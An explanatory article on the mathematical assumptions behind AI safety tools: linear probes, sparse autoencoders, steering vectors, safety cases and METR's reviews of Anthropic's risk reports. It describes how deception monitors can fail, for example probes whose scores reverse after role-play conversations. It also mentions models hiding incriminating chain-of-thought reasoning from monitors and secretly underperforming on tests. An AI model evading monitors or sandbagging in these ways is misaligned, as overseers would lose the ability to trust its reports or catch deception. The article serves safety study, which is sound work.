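# The mathematical assumptions behind AI safety techniques, and when they fail

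## What a mathematical assumption does in a safety technique

Many AI safety techniques rely on a calculation, such as a score meant to reveal whether a model is lying, a bound on how often it fails, or an estimate of which training documents produced a behaviour. Each calculation depends on assumptions about the model or the world, for example that a concept corresponds to a straight line inside the model, or that two safeguards fail independently of each other. People usually choose these assumptions because they make the mathematics tractable, which is not evidence that they are true. Some false assumptions are harmless, but others make a dangerous system look safe.

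### Models, training and probability

Most of the techniques apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These models take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. The list a layer computes for one token is an *activation*. A toy activation might be (2, −1, 0.5), but real activations have thousands of entries, so each is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in this space that researchers take to represent one concept.

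The model turns the activation from its last layer into a *probability distribution* over the next token. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes. After the words "The capital of France is", a model might give 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens. For a continuous quantity, such as one coordinate of an activation, the distribution gives a probability to each range of values.

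Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. It adjusts them to lower a *loss*, a formula that returns a larger number for a worse output. In next-token prediction, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

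Reward training usually comes afterwards. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Researchers call the score a *proxy reward* because it stands in for what people want.

None of this requires anyone to understand the parameters. The engineers who design a model can often follow its reasoning only by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). To learn more, they have to infer it from activations, losses and test scores, which requires simplifying assumptions.

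### Five simplifying properties

A function is *linear* if adding two inputs adds their outputs and scaling an input scales its output by the same factor. The score 2x + 3y is linear. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 2 and 3, and their sum (1, 1) scores 5. The product xy is not linear, since the same two inputs each give 0 but their sum gives 1. A linear probe is a small classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, so it can represent 2x + 3y but not xy.

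*Additivity* is a looser property. A total is additive if it equals the sum of separate contributions from its parts, where each contribution can be any function of its part. If three steps have rewards of 2, 3 and −1, the total is 4 in any order. The value of two halves of a key is not additive, because each half is worth 0 alone and the pair might be worth 10.

A loss is *convex* if it is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. For x², the line from (−1, 1) to (3, 9) has height 5 at x = 1, where the curve has height 1. The function (x² − 1)² is not convex because it has valleys of height 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 and rises to height 1 between them, above the line joining their lowest points.

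A *Gaussian* quantity follows the bell curve, so extreme values are very rare. It lands more than 3 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above its average about once in 740 draws, and more than 6 above about once in a billion. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values far more often. If one produces values beyond 3 as often as the Gaussian does, but the frequency of values beyond a given distance falls only with the cube of that distance, a value beyond 6 turns up about once in 5,900 draws.

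Cases are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) if each comes separately from one unchanging source. If a model fails on one prompt in ten, two i.i.d. prompts will both produce failures one time in a hundred. But if the second prompt is a slight rewording of the first, both may produce failures close to one time in ten. The source may also change between testing and use, which researchers call distribution shift.

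### Three jobs for an assumption

The effect of losing one of these properties depends on how it was used. Sometimes it is the premise of a theorem. For example, any local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, meaning that a point with no lower neighbours is as low as the loss goes anywhere. To prove this, suppose there were a lower point somewhere else. The straight line to that point would slope downward from the start, and since the curve lies on or below the line, some neighbours of the supposed minimum would already be lower than it, which is a contradiction. The proof uses convexity only to show that the curve lies on or below the line, but without that step there is no guarantee. Training a neural network often still produces a good result, but confidence in the result has to come from experiment.

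In other techniques, the assumption is a convenient way to get a formula. For example, an engineer might want an alarm that goes off on one ordinary input in a thousand. If the alarm's scores on ordinary inputs are Gaussian, the threshold should be 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The formula gives the same number when the scores aren't Gaussian, so the alarm may go off too often or too rarely. This kind of error is often easy to fix. The engineer can run 100,000 ordinary inputs and adjust the threshold until about 100 of them set off the alarm.

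The remaining job is harder to check because the assumption is an interpretation of a result. If a probe correctly sorts 95 of 100 statements into true and false, its accuracy on those statements doesn't depend on any assumption. But concluding that the model represents truth along the probe's direction also requires the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions.

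Levine gives a hypothetical example in which a team calculates a score correctly but wrongly assumes that it measures usefulness. The team defines the desired behaviour of an AI tool for proving inequalities, measures that behaviour, then trains, tests and deploys the tool. The tool has a high pass rate on a benchmark that consists largely of short template problems, but the mathematician who uses the tool needs one non-trivial lemma. It also passes on examples withheld from training, because those reuse the same forms and substitutions as the training examples. It sometimes produces a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

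The same assumption can have different roles in different techniques. An engineer who fits a bell curve to activations assumes they are Gaussian for convenience. One family of robustness certificates has Gaussian noise as a premise, and the premise holds because the engineer adds that noise to the model's input.

### When a false assumption matters

How much a false assumption matters for safety depends on whether it is false in the setting where the technique runs, how large the resulting error is, whether the error makes the system look safer or more dangerous than it is, and whether the person using the technique would notice.

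Almost no real quantity is exactly Gaussian, and almost no set of tests is exactly i.i.d., so knowing that an assumption is false is not enough to judge a technique that relies on it. The size of the error depends on which part of the assumption the technique uses. In the heavy-tailed example above, someone who wrongly assumed a Gaussian would get the probability of values beyond 3 standard deviations exactly right but underestimate the probability of values beyond 6 by a factor of roughly 170,000.

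Errors on the side of caution tend to come to light in ordinary use, while false reassurance can last for a long time. If an alarm set to go off on one input in a thousand goes off on one in fifty, the staff who handle the alarms will complain within days. If it doesn't go off during a real failure, they have no reason to complain until the damage shows.

The designers of a test can sometimes choose whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy against severe harm, discusses what it calls a naive argument that if the developer's own testers cannot get a model to do harm, outsiders cannot either. The argument assumes that outsiders try no harder than the testers, and it gives false reassurance whenever they do. The paper proposes giving the testers extra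 advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds to get past. The testers and the attackers are still not equivalent, but the test now tends to overestimate the risk.

### The safety case

This starts to matter to outsiders when a developer uses such results to argue that a system is fit for release. The formal version is a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to fields such as car making, healthcare and the safety of high-rise buildings.

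A safety case is usually a tree. The top is a goal, such as that the system will not lead to a catastrophe. This is divided into narrower goals, one for each hazard, and the branches end in evidence. An argument has to connect the evidence to the goals. Feakins and colleagues object to a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, without such an argument. The missing argument should state the assumptions. Poor scores on hacking tests support the claim only if the tests drew out everything the model can do and the test tasks resemble what real attackers would attempt.

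Their larger complaint is that AI developers write safety cases at the end of development and argue, in effect, that a system is safe because testing found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, with testing as one step among many. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that rubber-stamps a decision.

One defence is to list in advance the ways an argument could fail, which practitioners call defeaters, so that reviewers can see them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a list. One entry concerns the argument that a model is incapable of serious harm, which relies on a comparison with human performance. An AI might use strategies that no human would, so the comparison may understate the risk and give false reassurance, and the list offers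 no alternative threshold. This defeater remains unresolved for that part of the safety case, and the case as a whole relies more heavily on controls around the model.

Stating an assumption in writing also lets testers target it. Shah and colleagues propose that developers explain in detail why their safeguards against misuse should be sufficient, identify the key assumptions, and run stress tests designed to break them.

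METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much can depend on asking whether an assumption holds. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, was checking Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected the argument to depend on. Several concerned the chain of thought, including the assumption that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception. Such a penalty can teach a model to leave incriminating reasoning out of the text, where a monitor would otherwise find it. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still judged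 the risk to be low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited.

A similar gap appeared the next year in an argument by Anthropic, which METR examined in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other sciences, reasoning that if Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, it could not dangerously automate anything else. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it. The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff members about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50%, which covers both 1% and 49%. Anthropic also followed up with five respondents whose first answers implied more risk, which METR warned could push answers towards lower risk. METR accepted that catastrophic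 risk was very low, but needed outside evidence, including its own tests, to reach that conclusion.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) was also mixed. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The overall conclusion held up in all three reviews. In the first two, this was partly because the models were not yet capable enough for the weak steps to matter, and that margin shrinks as models improve.

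### What developers leave unstated

After an international summit on AI in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company sets out the key technical assumptions behind its protections against loss of control. The paper's examples are that no model is secretly underperforming on tests, and that the chain of thought faithfully records the model's reasoning. To get a full score, a company would also have to stress-test its assumptions and give confidence levels.

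Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%. It acknowledged that such protections depend on assumptions, but did not list the assumptions behind any particular one. Meta received 25% for recognising that deception by a model could undermine test results. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic each scored 10%, and xAI, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere scored 0%. Multiplying out the weights that Stelling and colleagues assigned gives this criterion only 0.75% of the overall score, so a company could rank well without stating any assumptions.

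These scores cover only the companies' frameworks, in Anthropic's case a May 2025 version that the company has since replaced. They do not count other publications, such as the one in which Shah and colleagues state several background assumptions and explain how their strategy depends on each. One of these assumptions is that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. A low score therefore means that a company has not committed in its framework to stating and defending its assumptions. Its engineers may still know them well, but outsiders cannot tell without independent audits.

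## Concepts as directions inside a model

Most tools for reading or changing what happens inside a language model rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions. Examples include linear probes for deception and steering vectors meant to make a model more honest. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to words. In 2013, researchers noticed that the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" was roughly equal to "woman" minus "man". If the same vector leads from each male word to its female counterpart, adding it to "king" should give something close to "queen".

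The pattern was uneven from the start. GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, completed 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Even so, the idea spread, and while only five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, another 447 used it in 2025 alone.

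Papers that describe concepts as directions inside a model do not all make the same claim. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished the weak claim that some of the concepts a network uses correspond to directions from the strong claim that all of them do. Smith, who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence supported the weak claim well but considered the strong claim much more speculative.

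### Three meanings of "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that a model represents a single concept, such as male versus female, linearly. The *subspace* claim is that the vector differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", all point the same way. The *measurement* claim is that a linear probe can read the concept from an activation. The *intervention* claim is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

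Park and colleagues proved that these claims are connected, and the main step is short. The model has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. If λ is the activation from the last layer, the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Taking the ratio of two probabilities cancels everything else:

ln[P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

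The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of λ, which is what a linear probe computes. If the subspace claim holds, "woman" minus "man" points the same way as "queen" minus "king", so the same probe direction works for both pairs. Adding a vector v to λ changes the left-hand side by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so "queen" becomes more likely relative to "king" if that product is positive. The choice between English and French stays the same if v is perpendicular to the difference between "king" and "roi".

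The vector that measures a concept is usually different from the vector that changes it. Park and colleagues showed that the two coincide when angles are measured in a particular way, based on the covariance of the word vectors. They did not use ordinary angles because training does not fix them. Stretching all the word vectors along one axis and shrinking the activations to match would change the angles but leave every probability the same.

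In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, 26 of the 27 concepts tested had a common direction, the exception being the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word. The evidence about the angles between directions is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions this method and a follow-up find occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

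The proofs cover only the last layer. They start from the formula exp(λ·γ(y)), and only the last activation enters a dot product with the word vectors. An activation from the middle of the model still passes through several non-linear layers, so the log-ratio is no longer a weighted sum of that activation's coordinates, and the first step of the proof fails. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. But Lee and colleagues found that probes and steering vectors tend to work best in the middle layers, while researchers have found non-linear representations most often in the last one. Nobody has explained this mismatch, and until someone does, the theorems do not justify using a probe in the middle of a model.

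*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The difference shows in a toy example with two concepts, similar to one in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026). Suppose a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) then measures "cat" perfectly, giving 1 for a cat text, 0 for a happy text, and 1 for a happy cat text, whose activation is (2, 1). The probe for "happy" is (0, 1). But using the cat probe as a steering vector, by adding (1, −1) to an activation, would raise the cat score by 2 and lower the happiness score by 1. The correct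 steering vector for "cat" is (1, 0), which raises the cat score by 1 and leaves the happiness score unchanged.

### What a board game showed about choosing the concept

The best-known early evidence for directions in the middle layers comes from OthelloGPT, a small eight-layer model. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they capture. Researchers trained the model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the board state from the model's activations, but linear probes did badly. This looked like evidence against the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions.

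*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black", "white" and "empty" with "mine", "yours" and "empty", as seen by the player about to move. Linear probes using the old labels classified squares correctly 62–75% of the time, depending on the layer. Always guessing the most common state for that square at that point in the game is right 62% of the time. With the new labels, linear probes were right 91% of the time at the input and more than 99% in the later layers.

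The reason is that a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. A linear probe cannot compute this product, even if m and t each have a direction. A non-linear probe can compute it, which is why the original probes for colour worked.

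So when a linear probe fails, the researchers may have picked the wrong concept. In Othello there were only a few candidates to try, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Deception might well be a product of two concepts too. A false statement is deceptive if the speaker presents it as true, but not if it is a line in a novel. If a model has one direction for "false" and another for "presented as true", a linear probe for deception could do badly even though the activation contains all the information needed to detect it.

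A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it. Nanda and colleagues tested this by adding directions to OthelloGPT's activations that should change who owned a disc, then comparing the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the added directions, so the model does use these directions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a four-layer version used the board information to choose its moves but a one-layer version did not, even though linear probes could still read the board from it.

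Even in the full model, from about halfway through the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has simpler ways to find legal moves late in the game, when few squares are empty. A monitor that read only the model's representation of the board would miss these simpler methods.

### Circles, spirals and shells

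*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found several concepts that have no direction of their own, and even one is enough to refute the strong form. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes a given number of days after another. Engels and colleagues confirmed this by changing the position on the circle and observing the effect on the answers.

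A circle suits the task because the week repeats. It puts Sunday next to Monday, where a straight line would put them at opposite ends. Moving forward three days is always a rotation of about 154 degrees. But no fixed vector represents "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

Any circle can be described by two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues had to rule out that the weekday circle was just a combination of two ordinary concepts. They call a representation reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. The weekday circle was much closer to irreducible than typical groups of directions were.

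The circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a plane. A linear probe can pick out any single day, since a straight line can separate one point on the circle from the other six. Someone who trained seven such probes could get excellent accuracy on all of them and conclude that the model has a separate direction for each weekday. But the probes would reveal nothing about how the model counts days.

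Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Several models place numbers on a spiral when they add two-digit numbers, and Llama 3 70B also places the elements of the periodic table on a spiral. A recurrent network, an older type of model that reads text one token at a time, stored the position of tokens in concentric shells, where the distance from the centre encodes the position. A direction alone cannot capture that distance.

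### Why the weak form is hard to refute

None of these examples refutes the weak form, which is only the claim that some concepts have directions. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying they didn't mean that concept. Evidence for the weak form also generalizes poorly, because finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models.

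They propose replacing it with narrower claims that could turn out to be false. Each would specify the model, the layer, the concept, the test data, the maximum error allowed for a linear probe, and whether the model uses the information or merely contains it. For example, for OthelloGPT at layer 4, with an error limit of 2% on ordinary games, the claim is true of who owns a disc but not of the disc's colour.

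Researchers rarely do this. The survey lists 38 papers that use the hypothesis as a reason for choosing linear tools, compared with 11 that offer supporting examples and six that offer counterexamples. One other paper examined when the hypothesis holds. It found directions for relations between things that often appear together in training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. If the hypothesis fails in a particular setting, the 38 papers' experimental results still stand, but the justification for using linear tools is weaker. Readers cannot know what a linear tool missed unless someone tries a non-linear alternative.

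### More concepts than dimensions

An activation with 5,000 coordinates can have at most 5,000 exactly perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The usual explanation for how a model represents them all is *superposition*, in which it gives concepts directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, but said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

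Superposition causes interference. Suppose an activation is the sum of the directions of all the concepts active in a text, each multiplied by its strength. A probe for deception then also responds slightly to any other active concept whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to the deception direction. If 20 other concepts are active and each adds 0.03, the probe gives 0.6 for a text with no deception in it. Interference can also be negative and hide real deception. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

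Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store m concepts, with at most k active at once, so that a decoder can accurately recover each concept's strength. If the decoder can be any algorithm, classical results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. The decoder searches for the simplest combination of concepts that could have produced the activation. If the decoder has to be a linear probe, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement of the concepts works with far fewer.

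The number of dimensions needed grows with k² because of interference between concepts. For k active concepts to cause a total error below ε, each should contribute less than about ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is roughly √(log m / d). Setting this overlap equal to ε/k gives d = k² log m / ε².

With a million concepts, and leaving out constants and ε, the two formulas give:

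| Concepts active at once | Any decoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 920 | 138,000 |

Both formulas allow the number of concepts to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the idea that a model can store a great many. But even when a model stores a concept as a direction, there may be no linear probe that reads it reliably, especially in texts that involve many concepts at once. In that case, a low probe score would be falsely reassuring. Adding a constant and a simple non-linear function to the probe's output barely helps.

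The bounds cannot be used to determine whether a particular model is over the limit, for two reasons. They require every possible combination of k concepts to be readable, but the combinations in real texts may be easier to read. The proof that linear probes need so many dimensions also leaves its constant unspecified.

### "The monitor reads deception"

A developer might claim in a safety case that a probe will raise an alarm when the model deceives someone. For that claim to hold, the probe's direction must separate honest from deceptive examples in a test, and it must keep its meaning in the conversations where the probe runs. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second requirement for a related concept, factuality.

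Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question with both answers and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. The probe worked well on new questions when no conversation preceded them.

The first test was a short exchange in which the user announced that it was opposite day and two questions were answered incorrectly. The probe's scores reversed, and false answers now looked factual. Perhaps the probe had only learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that still scored true answers as factual on opposite day.

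Then they replayed longer conversations, including one in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The improved direction still worked on basic science questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. They measured this by subtracting the score of the false answer from the score of the true one. For example, if the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the margin is 3, and if the scores swap, it is −3. The margin went from positive to negative for chakra questions, and also for questions about consciousness in a conversation on that subject.

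The model's own answers changed too. It answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation and none afterwards, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing. In a script where two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Larger models may therefore be more prone to it, although the smallest may just make less use of context. Steering also had the opposite of its usual effect after the chakra conversation, but not after the one about consciousness.

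This error is dangerous in a monitor, because the monitor would approve false statements in just those conversations where the model had started making strange claims. An engineer who checked the probe partway through with a few science questions would miss the error, because the probe would still work on those questions.

The study covers only a few conversations, and the main results come from one family of models. A second model, Qwen3 14B, showed the same reversal in the opposite-day test, but answered the harder questions too poorly for the other tests. The experiments also applied the probes to answers that were already in the text, so they do not show whether the model uses the direction. Finally, the probes tested for factuality rather than deception. A direction for deception might be more stable, but a developer would have to test it in long conversations and role play.

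In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) make the linear probe more flexible by adding terms that multiply coordinates of the activation together. The second-order terms are squares of weighted sums, which is enough to handle the Othello problem, since m × t = ((m + t)² − (m − t)²)/4. They train the terms one order at a time, keeping the earlier ones fixed. The probe can then stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and calculate the higher-order terms only for doubtful cases, which keeps the average amount of computation low.

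They tested this on harmful user prompts with four models of up to 30 billion parameters. In some models it was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe on particular categories of harm, so linear probes were missing information that the activations contained. That is a good reason to try non-linear monitors. But a flexible monitor may compute the concept from other information in the activation, so its success does not show that the model represents harmfulness. And if its training data contain no conversations like the one about chakras, it could fail in the same way as a linear probe.

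### "We have listed the model's concepts"

The more ambitious claim is that researchers could list everything a model represents and check the list for danger. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder E turns the activation into a long list of numbers, with any negative ones set to zero. A decoder D multiplies each number by its direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

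‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries)

where ReLU is the step that removes negative numbers. The first part penalises a poor reconstruction of x, and the second penalises using too many directions. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty that they can optimise. Each row of the encoder is in effect a linear probe with a cut-off at zero, so the limits on linear decoding apply to it as well.

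The method has found many recognisable concepts. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing it made the model mention the bridge in its answers. This is good evidence for the weak form. But the dictionary had 34 million entries, and Anthropic's researchers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more to find.

A bigger dictionary is not necessarily more complete. Suppose a model represents six concepts separately, three colours and three shapes. A large autoencoder might instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. With enough entries, it could memorise every activation in its training data. An autoencoder also tends to cover the weekday circle with many separate directions, because the penalty on non-zero coefficients discourages it from describing the circle with two coordinates. Engels and colleagues found the circles only by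 grouping similar dictionary entries, and someone who read the entries one at a time would probably miss them.

Smith argued that the plan to list all the features and check each one needs the strong form of the hypothesis, and also needs each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand. A direction might instead count the steps in an internal procedure, which would be hard to recognise from the texts that activate it. Some knowledge may have no direction at all. A chess program can move knights correctly because of how its many parts work together, without any part that represents the rule. If a language model had a harmful goal in this form, the goal would not appear in any dictionary of features. Smith later wrote that the essay should have said outright that the strong hypothesis is wrong, and that autoencoders are useful for exploration rather than for finding a model's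 true variables.

Even a correct list of concepts would not explain how the model uses them. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which describes its claims as low-confidence, says that superposition also affects the weights between layers. If researchers use those weights to work out which concepts influence which, many of the connections they find will result from interference.

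In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in user prompts, including types of prompt absent from the training data. Plain linear probes on the activations did almost perfectly. Probes using a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team then gave autoencoders lower priority. Both methods use directions, so the result does not count against the weak form. It suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information that the plain probe could use.

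A dictionary can still provide evidence that a model has a concept, especially if changing the concept's direction changes the model's behaviour as expected. A concept's absence from the dictionary is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the model might represent the concept as a circle, as a product of other concepts, or without any direction at all. A developer who wants to argue that a model has no harmful goals because none turned up in the dictionary would first have to rule out these possibilities.

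## Steering a model by adding a vector

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. It leaves the parameters unchanged, and a few hundred examples are enough to build the vector. Researchers have used it to make models refuse less often, invent fewer facts or flatter users less. It is attractive for safety because it might let a developer strengthen or weaken a behaviour without side effects.

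### How to build a steering vector

The usual method starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model. For example, one question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. One copy ends with the letter of the patient answer, and the other with the letter of the impatient one. The experimenter records the model's layer 13 activation at that letter in each copy.

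Averaging over 250 pairs gives two points, μ₊ for the texts with the behaviour and μ₋ for the texts without it. The steering vector is their difference, s = μ₊ − μ₋. When the model answers a new question, the program adds λs to the output of layer 13 at every step, where the experimenter chooses the number λ. For example, if μ₊ = (3, 1) and μ₋ = (1, 2), then s = (2, −1), and adding λs with λ = 1 moves μ₋ to μ₊.

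Under the linear representation hypothesis, moving an activation a in the right direction should raise the odds of a behaviour, meaning the probability that the output shows it divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the simplest case,

ln odds(a + λs) = ln odds(a) + λk

where k is a constant. If k = 2 and the behaviour starts at 10%, λ = 1 raises it to 45% and λ = 2 raises it to 86%.

The formula assumes that one direction works for every input, with the same k, and that equal increases in λ add equal amounts to the log-odds. Steering several behaviours at once also requires their vectors to add up without interfering. For two competing next words, the formula follows from Park and colleagues' proof, but that proof covers only the last layer, and researchers usually steer at middle layers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025)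 says it is unclear precisely why steering works.

### One direction for every input

Braun tested each vector on 500 new questions by comparing the logits of the two possible answers, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Steering favoured the intended answer on average, but made it less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, because the model may already have strongly preferred one of the two. Still, a developer steering a model towards honesty would not want to make any honest answer less likely.

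Steering worked better on datasets whose pairs had differences pointing in similar directions. Each pair gives a difference between activations with and without the behaviour, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs have the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), each difference has a length of about 3.2, but their average, (1, 0), has a length of only 1 because the second components cancel out. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour formed two separate clusters along the steering vector.

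Braun tried seven ways of writing the training texts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosines between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Yet their average success was similar, and every version moved between 29% and 43% of the questions the wrong way. Braun concludes that the model often represents these behaviours non-linearly, so no constant vector can approximate them well.

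In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in which concepts are still directions but can overlap. For each input, they take the difference between the activations for the ordinary prompt and for the same prompt with an instruction to express the concept. This difference is the ideal steering direction for that input, and they picture it as the axis of a cylinder. A vector averaged over many inputs usually points partly along the axis and partly sideways. The sideways part can strengthen the intended concept or its competitors, depending on its direction. Since the axis and the mixture of concepts vary from input to input, a vector that helps steer the model on one input can hinder steering on another.

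The favourable sideways directions are hard to predict because a model has more concepts than dimensions. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could mean that the third concept changed or that the first two changed together, and the vector is the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues proved that the steering vector and the difference vector are therefore not enough to predict reliably whether steering will work on an input.

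They tested the account on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Shrinking the sideways part of the steering vector kept the output coherent for longer, but the concept then appeared only at larger multiples. They also checked whether inputs with similar difference vectors responded to steering at similar strengths. In the results they show for Gemma, the correlation was practically zero (−0.034). This fits the cylindrical account, but also any other account in which the difference vector leaves out something important.

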